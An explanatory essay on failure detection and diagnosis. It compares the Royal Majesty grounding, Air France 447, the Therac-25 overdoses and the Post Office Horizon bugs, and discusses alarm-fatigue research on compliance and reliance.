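By the end, the ship was about 17 miles off its track. It had drifted off at an average of only half a knot while moving forward at 14 knots or more. Even that slow drift would have put the true and displayed positions 200 metres apart after about a quarter of an hour.

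The *Royal Majesty* therefore had all three forms of failure at once. The chirp and the letters were explicit failure signals, the silent position alarm was a missed alert, and the map, which the officers spent their watches looking at, showed a plausible wrong output.

### Clues on the way to Nantucket

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master (the captain) required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so by the time of the grounding they should have read its screen more than thirty times with SOL and DR showing. They all testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them. This looks like the "looking-but-not-seeing" that Manzey and colleagues suspected in some of their participants. The plotting also gave false reassurance, since the marks on the chart matched the map on the screen only because both came from the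 same receiver.

The officers had other ways to discover the error as the ship neared the coast.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence of the error | Officers' response |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | Loran-C, which should have put the ship many miles west of the GPS position | The chief officer testified that the positions differed by about a mile |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy on radar, probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck | The chief officer took it for the BA buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes |
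| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights, off the port side | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing |
| 20:42 to 20:46 | Radio calls from fishing boats to a "cruise boat" | Nobody answered the calls |
| By 21:45 | No sign of BB, the next buoy in the lanes | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| Last hour | Water shallow enough to trigger the depth alarm | The alarm was at its harbour setting of 0 metres and stayed silent |
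| After 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |

The chief officer's account of his Loran-C checks is hard to believe. He said Loran-C put the ship a mile southeast of the GPS position. If the drift was steady, the ship was actually about 14 miles west of the GPS position at 17:00. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C receiver was faulty and concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing the two systems.

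His mistake about the buoy is easier to understand. He expected to find BA at a certain time, bearing and distance, and an echo appeared there. It probably came from another buoy, about 15 miles from BA, and the NTSB considers the match a coincidence. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy, and he thought visual confirmation unnecessary because the GPS and the map showed the ship on track. He then told the master that the ship had passed BA. The master took this as evidence that the ship was on track, although the identification of the buoy had depended on the map.

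The second officer admitted that he had not seen BB. He said he had checked the GPS and was on track, and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". This doesn't excuse his false report to the master, but it shows how he dealt with the contradiction. A missing buoy could mean that the ship was in the wrong place or that the radar had missed it, and the map made the second explanation seem much more likely. The NTSB gives no explanation from him for ignoring the red lights or the discoloured water. The lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes can't usually see.

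The fishermen knew the ship was in the wrong place. One of them said in Portuguese, "He is very wrong." But in English they only called the ship and gave a position, without urgency. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer was listening, but it thought not answering was reasonable because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was. An officer who trusted the map would assume the call was for another ship.

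A depth alarm set to the usual 3 metres might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. His radar was set to a range of six miles, but the twelve-mile range would have shown Nantucket.

At about 22:20, the ship veered to one side and then the other. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a range setting of twelve miles and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He checked the chart and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded at 22:25 before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt, and the repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

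The NTSB says the crew failed to detect the error for "more than 34 hours", which fits the time since the ship left port. About 33½ hours had passed since the first loss of signal at 12:52.

### From the autopilot alarm to the stall

France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, waited almost two years for flight 447's recorders, which were on the seabed. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the sequence of events to the second. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. The captain had just left the cockpit for his rest. One co-pilot was responsible for flying the aircraft, and the other, who was more experienced, monitored the flight and dealt with faults.

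By 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of oncoming air. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, with a warning light and a sound known as the "cavalry charge", and so did the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

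The co-pilot flying said "I have the controls" almost immediately. The BEA points out that the alarm had alerted him to the disconnection, while the wrong airspeeds were much less conspicuous. He raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb rapidly. The BEA offers several possible reasons for this, including surprise, concentration on keeping the wings level and his earlier wish to climb, but it can't determine which was right.

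Eleven seconds after the alarm, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". This was a good start on a diagnosis, although the BEA isn't certain that he fully understood what had happened. Neither man called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The other co-pilot began reading out fault messages about the loss of automatic thrust and the change in the flight controls. The computers had detected the sudden fall in several measured speeds, but no message identified the airspeeds as unreliable, so the pilots had to work out the cause from its effects.

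He did notice the climb and told his colleague to descend. The co-pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed. At 2:10:51, a synthetic voice began repeating "stall" and continued for 54 seconds. The co-pilot flying applied full thrust and raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then started to fall.

By about 2:11:06, all three airspeed displays were consistent again, at 185 knots. The fault that had disconnected the autopilot had lasted about a minute, but the pilots had flown a working aircraft into a stall and now had to diagnose that instead.

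When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The airspeed readings then became invalid again, and the stall warning stopped while the stall was at its worst. When the co-pilot who was flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning resumed. Anyone who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone aboard died.

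The co-pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. Less than a minute after the long stall warning began, he said he had the impression they "have speed", reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The flight director, a pair of green bars on his main display that show a pilot where to point the nose, may also have influenced him. The bars disappeared when the speeds failed, but came back on their own and at times directed him to raise the nose. The BEA thinks their return made them more credible and that he probably tried to follow them. The procedure that the pilots didn't use includes switching the bars off. Guidance that looked normal but was wrong for the situation thus seems to have worsened an accident that began with an obvious failure.

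### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

The two accidents show that an explicit signal can help people detect a failure much sooner without ensuring that they find its cause. The ship's officers took about 33½ hours to realise that anything was wrong, but the master understood the immediate danger within five minutes of the first lurch. After the grounding, a comparison of the GPS and Loran-C positions showed him the error. The pilots of flight 447 noticed a failure within seconds but still hadn't recognised the stall when the aircraft hit the sea.

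The content of the signal matters here. The spreadsheet's error code helped the user find the faulty cell, but the autopilot alarm indicated only that the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. The messages that followed did little to explain why the autopilot had disconnected.

After the alarm, one of the pilots also had to take over the aircraft immediately, before either knew what had failed. The ship's officers could have spent ten minutes comparing positions without putting anyone in danger. The pilot's first large movements of the controls did more damage than the missing airspeed readings. According to the BEA, the aircraft would practically have held level flight without any nose-up or nose-down input, although the pilot would have had to keep the wings level. Fast detection is much less valuable when people have to improvise a first response than when they already know a safe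 one.

The ship's five minutes and the aircraft's four don't measure the same skill. The master could see an island on his radar. The pilots were flying at night in cloud, at an altitude where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small, and their situation changed every few seconds. The two cases show that a failure that is easy to detect can still be hard to diagnose, but they don't show that failures with alarms are generally harder to diagnose.

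### Other explanations

The design of the displays contributed to both accidents. On the ship, the failure signals were small, brief and in another room, while the wrong position was on a large map at the main console. The aircraft's pilots had many signals but too little explanation of them, so more warnings probably would not have helped. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot alarm and the long stall warning, and the BEA thinks the noise may have prevented the pilots from recognising the stall warning.

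The ship's officers also lacked an independent position check. Their Loran-C receiver worked, so the fault was mainly one of habit. Under the rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile, comparing the receivers was not too much trouble. Suppose an hourly comparison takes one minute and the GPS fails in this way once in three years, about as long as the ship had been in service. Checking every hour for three years would take about 440 hours of work. Preventing a $7 million loss would make each of those hours worth roughly $16,000, even without counting the danger to the people aboard. The failure rate is based on a single event and could be badly wrong, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion.

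Flight 447 shows a limit of such checks. The aircraft had three systems for measuring airspeed, but the same ice could block more than one probe. (How well independent checks work as a remedy is a question for later.)

Workload explains much more about the aircraft than the ship. The ship was in calm seas with visibility of at least ten miles, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. In Parasuraman's experiments, people with no other task caught nearly all the gauge faults, so a quiet watch should have helped the ship's officers. But those participants saw faults every few minutes. The officers had used the GPS for years and trusted it more than their other instruments, and the NTSB suggests that this history made a second source seem unnecessary to them.

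Training was poor in both cases. None of the ship's officers had taken a formal course on its integrated navigation system, and the second officer had learned it in three weeks on the job. They needed practice in recognising that the system had failed. More instruction about the SOL and DR symbols would probably not have prevented the accident, because they already knew what those meant. The aircraft's two co-pilots had both practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but without the many fault messages that appeared in the real event. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

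Two accidents can't show how much each of these factors contributed. On the ship, a loud GPS alarm and a Loran-C comparison would probably each have made up for the lack of the other. Either might have prevented the grounding, so it makes little sense to call one omission the real cause. Comparing the ship with the aircraft doesn't help much either, because they differed in almost everything else as well as the signal.

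The *Royal Majesty*'s earlier voyages offer a better comparison. Its GPS had often become unreliable for a few minutes, which the crew called "chopping". The receiver chirped and showed SOL and DR, as it did on the accident voyage, but the autopilot's loud alarm usually sounded too and the map jumped about. The officers noticed these episodes and had worked out a routine for handling them. They missed the failure on the accident voyage, when the equipment was the same but the loud alarm didn't sound and the map didn't jump. This is fairly good evidence that the form of the signal mattered.

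This evidence isn't conclusive, because the officers could only report the episodes they had noticed. The earlier episodes may also have changed how they responded to the later one. The NTSB suggests that the officers had seen SOL and DR so often that they paid little attention to either, and that they had come to rely on the loud alarm, which was meant as a backup. If so, the alarm's past success helps explain why they took its silence to mean that the GPS was working.

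On Flight 447, the co-pilot flying the plane responded immediately to the autopilot alarm, but he didn't lower the nose in response to a stall warning that lasted almost a minute. Both signals were loud, but he had learned to take manual control by reflex after a disconnection and had almost no experience of stall warnings at high altitude. Practice may explain the difference, but he was also under far more strain by the time of the long stall warning, and he had already heard the warning sound briefly and stop.

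Both accidents also come from a biased sample, since investigators seldom write long reports about failures that someone caught in time. If the chief officer had properly compared the receivers at 17:00, the loose cable would only have needed a repair. The BEA partly corrected for this bias by studying earlier flights that had temporarily lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude. Those crews hadn't applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and almost all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. The BEA judged that such incidents did not endanger the flight as long as the aircraft's speed, pitch and thrust did not change. Pilots apparently often diagnosed this situation poorly, and on flight 447 the poor diagnosis became fatal when combined with the climb.

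## The Therac-25 radiation machine: error messages that operators learned to dismiss

Unlike the co-pilots of flight 447, who had almost no experience of stall warnings at cruising altitude, operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine saw error messages often. The machine stopped so frequently, and with so little harm, that they got used to restarting it with a single key. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six cancer patients massive overdoses. In four of these accidents, the machine stopped by itself and showed that treatment was paused, and in three of the four the operator turned the beam on again. The Therac-25 is therefore the main counterexample to the idea that people investigate when a system shows that it has failed.

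The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. In a later retelling, *Medical Devices*, Leveson notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the record has gaps. Some of the most useful evidence comes from an operator's testimony in a lawsuit.

### The machine and the six overdoses

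Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, installed eleven Therac-25 machines in the United States and Canada. The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much electron current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed much of the beam. In electron treatment, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. The main danger was that an electron beam strong enough for X-ray treatment would reach the patient without the target and filter in its path.

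AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, most of it written by one programmer. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors.

| Date and place | Signs at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | The patient felt a "red-hot sensation" | The technician told her that a burn was not possible |
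| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | An "H-tilt" message, a "no dose" display and five pauses | The operator restarted the beam four times; AECL suspected a faulty switch |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Striped reddening of the skin after a treatment | AECL replied that its machine could not have caused it |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | "Malfunction 54" and a low dose reading | The operator restarted the beam once; AECL suggested an electrical fault |
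| April 1986, Tyler | "Malfunction 54", a loud noise and the patient's moans | The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault |
| January 1987, Yakima | A pause with no dose reading | The operator restarted the beam once; AECL found a second software fault |

A single treatment is usually about 200 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation). The Marietta physicist estimated his patient's dose at 15,000 to 20,000 rads. Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses. The last Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to the overdose.

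### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. The operator left him on the table in the shielded room and went to her terminal outside. She was experienced and typed the prescription quickly. For the treatment type she entered "x", for X-ray, instead of "e", for electron, a common slip because most of her patients had X-rays.

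She pressed the up-arrow key to return to that line, changed the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready. She pressed B to turn it on. After a moment, the machine shut down and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". The dose display read 6 units, out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine shut down again with the same message and low reading.

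The first shot felt to the patient like an electric shock, or as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He knew from eight earlier treatments that this wasn't normal, and he was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P. The second shot felt like a shock to his arm. The operator didn't know any of this until he pounded on the door, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. A doctor saw intense reddening but suspected only an electric shock. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the machine correctly calibrated, and staff treated patients with it for the rest of the day. Later simulations suggested that the man, who died five months after the accident, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across.

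The cause was a silent defect in the software. After the operator finished entering a prescription, the machine took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. The software was supposed to check for changes to the prescription throughout that time, but it checked only at the beginning. The fault occurred only when the operator changed the treatment type and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds. The screen then showed the new type and the turntable moved to match it, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The "verified" on the screen was a plausible wrong output, displayed to the operator before any error message appeared.

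The dose reading was also misleading. The radiation was so intense that it saturated the chambers that measured the beam, so they registered a small dose instead of an enormous one. A sheet on the side of the machine described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. Even an operator who knew that would probably have seen 6 units delivered out of 202, concluded that the dose was too low, and pressed P to deliver the other 196.

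This makes Tyler a less clear counterexample than it first appears. The operator saw immediately that the machine had stopped, but she still had to work out whether it was safe to continue, and the number beside the message made it seem safe.

### Why she pressed P

Many of the machine's errors appeared as the word "malfunction" followed by a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual didn't mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. Neither manual indicated that any of the codes could mean danger to a patient.

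The messages were also routine. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that the machine stopped for so many reasons that she couldn't remember them all. Most had nothing to do with patient safety, and a technician or the physicist would get it running again. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to doses that were too low. The first operator had also been taught in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, the possible loss was a life, but based on everything she had been taught, its probability was close to zero.

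The Therac-25 made it easier to continue a treatment than to stop it. Faults it classed as serious caused a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset. Other faults only paused the machine, and the operator could press P to resume with the same settings, up to five times in a row. Malfunction 54 caused a pause. The operator treated it as minor because the machine had classed it that way, so she wasn't exactly ignoring the warning.

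Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue". They put more weight on the missing interlocks, the poor software engineering and AECL's failure to follow up reports. This must be right for the first shot at Tyler, since the message appeared only after the beam had come on. But the single-key restart also did harm. In the last Yakima accident, AECL's measurements suggested 4,000 to 5,000 rads for each attempt, so the operator roughly doubled the dose by pressing P. And if the March message had been a plain warning that the patient might have received an overdose, the hospital would have had little reason to look for an electrical fault, or to return the machine to use before the second Tyler patient arrived.

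### Earlier reports and the search for the fault

By March 1986, AECL had heard about possible overdoses at three other clinics. After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later to say it couldn't. After the Hamilton accident, they could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. AECL modified the design and told hospitals that the analysis showed an improvement by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be certain of the cause.

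When a Yakima patient later developed a striped burn, the staff doubted that the machine was responsible, partly because of that claimed improvement, but they wrote to AECL anyway. In a reply dated 24 February 1986, the company gave two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. AECL already knew about Hamilton, and according to an FDA memo it had received official notice of the Marietta patient's lawsuit the previous November.

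In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment rather than pause it, which would have prevented operators from resuming with the P key. AECL instead reduced the permitted number of restarts from five to three.

People investigated the first Tyler accident because it injured a patient, but they suspected the wrong cause. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and Hager recalled that AECL's staff told him they knew of no other such accidents. The engineers suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

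Four days later, the same operator was treating a man with skin cancer on his face. She made the same mistake, corrected it the same way and saw Malfunction 54 again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and then her patient moaning. She ran in, then went straight to Hager. The patient died three weeks later.

One operator saw the same message twice within three weeks and treated it as an emergency only the second time. The wording hadn't changed, but she could now hear the patient and knew that another patient had been hurt after the message appeared.

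Hager took the machine out of service at once. The operator remembered exactly which keys she had pressed, and she and Hager repeated the sequence until the message came up, according to Leveson and Turner. They discovered that the fault depended on the speed of the correction, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. His first dose measurement was about 804 rads, but he realised that his instrument had saturated, and after adjusting it he measured more than 4,000. An AECL engineer phoned the next day to report that he couldn't reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL soon measured 25,000 rads on its own machine. If the same defect caused the earlier cases, which nobody has established, AECL had missed it for ten months before the hospital found it in about a day.

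As its first remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. AECL was still revising its repair plan when the last Yakima overdose exposed a different fault. While the operator set up a treatment, the software counted its passes through a routine, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, with the turntable in a position meant only for a guide light. This was a missed alert, because the software did not check the turntable's position.

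The older Therac-20 contained the same defect that caused the Tyler accidents, but its protective circuits kept the beam off. Ever since a teaching centre in Chicago had acquired its Therac-20, fuses and breakers had tripped up to three times a week whenever new students used it. Nobody found the reason until the centre's physicist heard about the Therac-25 and traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of correcting entries. A tripped fuse is a very clear sign of failure, but the interruptions were easy to tolerate, and an inquiry would have benefited patients at other hospitals most.

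### Compliance and reliance

The operators' habit of pressing P is an example of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings that have often been false or, like most Therac-25 messages, unimportant.

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance and reliance much as others in the field do. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to take no action while it is silent. The Therac-25 operators showed low compliance when they restarted the machine after an error. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* showed high reliance when they took a silent position alarm to mean that the GPS was working.

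A sensible person would set the two separately, because a detector can deserve one and not the other. Suppose that a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs of some machine. A detector catches 99% of the faults and also gives a false alarm on 5% of the sound runs. (The numbers are invented.) In 100,000 runs:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Sound | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
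| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

When the detector stays silent, it is wrong only once in about 95,000 runs, so an operator can rely on its silence almost completely. But only 99 of its 5,094 alarms, or about 1.9%, are right. An operator who responds to them has an even chance of seeing 35 false alarms before her first true one, which is enough time to form a habit of dismissing them.

Most of the alarms are false because faults are rare, and a more sensitive detector would barely help. Even if it caught every fault, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the designer would have to cut false alarms from 5% of sound runs to about 0.1%. But an alarm still means a 1.9% chance of a fault, which is 19 times the usual chance. When a fault could kill someone, that is easily enough reason to stop, so the habit of ignoring the alarm can be both understandable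 and badly wrong.

### An experiment on false alarms and misses

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people do keep compliance and reliance separate. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 30-second trials each student completed.

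One group of students had no aid. Three other groups had an aid that said "one" to announce a failure. The aid was perfect for the first of these groups, gave many false alarms for the second and missed most failures for the third. The two faulty aids were each right on 48 of the 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Failures announced, of 40 | False alarms, in 40 sound trials | Response to announced failures | Response to all failures |
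|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 s | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 s | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 s | 0.88 s |

As expected, false alarms reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, and they were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students whose aid missed failures responded as fast as anyone when it gave an alarm.

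Students whose aid announced every failure but also gave false alarms relied on it less than expected. They could have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent and concentrated on the joystick. But in the seconds before any alarm or failure, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole aid as unreliable. With eight students in a group and one student excluded, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether misses can also lower compliance.

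But the students rarely dismissed a true alarm. Those with frequent false alarms still accepted 93% of the true ones and rejected about two-thirds of the false ones. For them the cry-wolf effect was a delay of a little over a second while they checked the gauge, and part of that delay was sensible caution. The Tyler operator had no working equivalent of the gauge, because her monitors were out of order and the dose display was wrong. She could only take the message seriously or press P.

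### Alarms in hospitals today

Modern hospital monitors produce far more alarms than the Therac-25 did. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review of intensive care, cites earlier estimates that between 72% and 99% of monitor alarms required no action. The upper estimate is worse than the rate for the invented detector.

Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, counted 565,413 alarms from devices that monitored the pulse and blood oxygen of 49 newborn babies in Nairobi. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. More than half of the oxygen alarms were for readings above the upper limit. Some of these were avoidable, because the study's protocol recommended switching off the upper-limit alarm for babies who weren't receiving extra oxygen, but staff did not do this consistently.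 The study didn't measure how the nurses responded, so it can't show that any of them had begun to ignore the alarms.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, the two busier of which averaged one every 30 seconds. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. They were slower when there were more alarms, but it took about 128 extra alarms an hour, slightly more than the busier departments' average load of 120, to add one second to the response to high-severity alarms. For low-severity alarms, fewer than five extra an hour had the same effect. Busy hours could slow people down for other reasons, and confirming an alarm isn't the same as examining the patient. Still, staff kept answering the serious alarms and let the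 minor ones wait. This works well as long as the machine classifies its alarms correctly, but staff who responded this way would have let the Therac-25's Malfunction 54 wait.

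## The Post Office Horizon system: wrong accounts that were taken for theft

Subpostmasters, the contractors who run branch post offices in the UK, usually noticed when their accounts went wrong, because money appeared to be missing. Many suspected the computer system, Horizon, and reported the problem, but the Post Office often suspected them instead. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some went to prison, some were financially ruined and some killed themselves.

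The most detailed public account of the software comes from *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by 550 former subpostmasters (the Law Gazette's count). In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge, Fraser (2019), found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions. He didn't decide what had happened at any particular branch, because he left the individual claims for later trials.

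### An ordinary balance with money missing

The Post Office introduced Horizon, supplied by ICL (later part of Fujitsu), from late 1999. It was each branch's till and account book. It recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and used these records to work out how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each four- or five-week trading period, the subpostmaster counted what she actually had and typed in the figures. If Horizon's figure was £10,000 and she had counted £9,000, she had a shortfall of £1,000.

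She had to deal with the shortfall before she could open for the next period. If it was under £150, she had to put the money into the till herself. If it was more, she could do that or "settle centrally", which meant paying the Post Office over time or having the sum deducted from her pay. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a Fujitsu witness testified that this was deliberate. So her accounts would show that she had accepted the figure, even if she had just phoned the helpline to say it was wrong.

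A shortfall comes from a failed check, because the record and the cash disagree, but the comparison can't show which of them is wrong. Horizon's figure was the amount the branch was supposed to have, so any difference looked like a fault in the cash. The plausible wrong output was this expected balance, which came with no error message. The two technical experts at the trial agreed that Horizon's automatic checks would miss some kinds of bug. Fraser found that Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to the bugs at issue.

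### One delivery recorded four times

Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, examines 29 suspected faults. One is named after the Dalmellington branch, where it was discovered in October 2015. The subpostmaster there was also responsible for part-time "outreach" services, which operate from a van or a village hall, and was transferring £8,000 in cash to them.

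The bug began with an automatic logout. Horizon should have closed a task that was still running, but left it on a list of unfinished tasks. After the subpostmaster logged back in and recorded the transfer, the software treated the transfer as incomplete because the list wasn't empty. The delivery screen stayed up with the Enter key still active. The subpostmaster pressed Enter three more times, and each time Horizon recorded another £8,000. It now had £32,000 on record for a transfer of £8,000, so £24,000 of the money in the accounts didn't exist.

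Double-entry bookkeeping does little to expose a transaction that is repeated in full. It catches mistakes by recording each transaction in two places, so that an error in one upsets the balance, but when both entries are repeated the accounts still balance.

The accounts would also have looked the same if somebody had accidentally recorded the same delivery twice. The Post Office's barrister put this to the subpostmasters' expert, apparently because he thought it helped the Post Office's case. Fraser thought it helped the subpostmasters, since it meant that the bug left no visible sign.

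Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases since February 2010, with 65 in the first year and between 6 and 16 in each year after that. The Post Office or the subpostmasters had already corrected 108 of them, without knowing that they had a common cause. Fraser found no evidence that any subpostmaster had paid for this bug. The bug is a useful example because its workings are so well documented, but it does not explain the money lost in the scandal.

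The Dalmellington bug shows how a fault can go unnoticed through more than a hundred corrections. The Post Office's expert, Worden, told the court that staff corrected mistakes in recording cash deliveries about 20,000 times a year. Over almost six years, that comes to nearly 120,000 corrections, and fewer than one in a thousand of them can have come from the bug. A clerk who attributed each case to a mistake at the counter was choosing the most likely explanation.

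But anyone who looked at the records together could easily have found the cases. Each pouch of cash had a barcode that was supposed to be unique, so a branch should never have received the same pouch twice. Fujitsu found the 112 cases by searching for pouches that appeared more than once, and the same search would have worked in 2011. Two of the cases, for £25,000 and £2,500, probably came from a small batch of barcodes that weren't unique.

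Horizon was supposed to stop a branch from recording a pouch twice, but in 2010 a different bug stopped this check from working. The query for earlier deliveries of a pouch used the wrong name for the pouch's number, so it never found one and Horizon always accepted the new delivery. The software raised no alert, and the subpostmaster had no way to know that the check wasn't working.

### From the helpline to the engineers

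A subpostmaster who doubted a figure phoned the Post Office's helpline. Calls passed on as possible software faults could reach Fujitsu's support centre, where engineers opened an incident log and compared the problem with a list of known errors. Many problems never reached the support centre. It received one call about the Dalmellington bug in 2015 and none in the five years before, although 96 of the 112 cases occurred in those five years, according to the yearly counts.

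Fujitsu's engineers could work quickly once they had a report. A bug introduced in 2010 left some old entries in a table, and a year later Horizon carried them into the accounts of 14 branches as if they were current. This gave one branch a false loss of £9,799.88 and another a false gain of £3,100. The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which cancelled the amounts but didn't ask Fujitsu to investigate. The entries came back at the same point the following year. This time, one branch's report reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013, and the engineers had found the cause by 28 February.

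This account comes from Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu, and Fraser thought Jenkins was trying to blame others for the delay. But if those dates are right, the report took more than a year to arrive and the diagnosis took three days. Cancelling the false losses was right for the two branches, but it also removed the pressure to find out what had caused the losses.

The response to a bug in February 2007 was very different. A new version of the software miscounted cash that branches sent away in several bags of the same coin. Subpostmasters called the service desk about the problem 526 times that month. Once Fujitsu had identified it, the company restored the old version overnight and then found 49 branches with a cash imbalance.

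Like the Dalmellington bug, the 2007 bug produced a wrong cash figure with no error message. It was discovered within weeks because many people complained at once, just after a software change that gave the engineers an obvious possible cause. The Dalmellington cases came in at less than one a month for most of the period, from branches that had no reason to know about each other's problems.

### Who held the evidence

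To tell a bug from theft or a user's mistake, an investigator had to know which keys someone had pressed, how Horizon had responded, and whether the same problem had occurred at other branches. The subpostmaster had less of this information than anyone else involved.

| Record | Held by | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a branch's transactions and events | Subpostmaster | Available for 42 days, later 60; printed on a till roll |
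| Central transaction and management data | Post Office | No record of individual keystrokes |
| Audit data, including keystrokes | Fujitsu | The Post Office had to ask for it, and Fujitsu had a scale of charges |
| Incident logs and lists of known errors | Fujitsu | Subpostmasters couldn't see whether others had reported the same fault |
| Logs of staff with special access | Fujitsu | None before 2009; no record of what staff did until July 2015 |

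The last row matters because Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's witnesses accepted that a transaction inserted by staff could look as if the subpostmaster had made it. Staff used one especially powerful kind of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Most of this was presumably ordinary support work, but the logs are too poor to confirm that.

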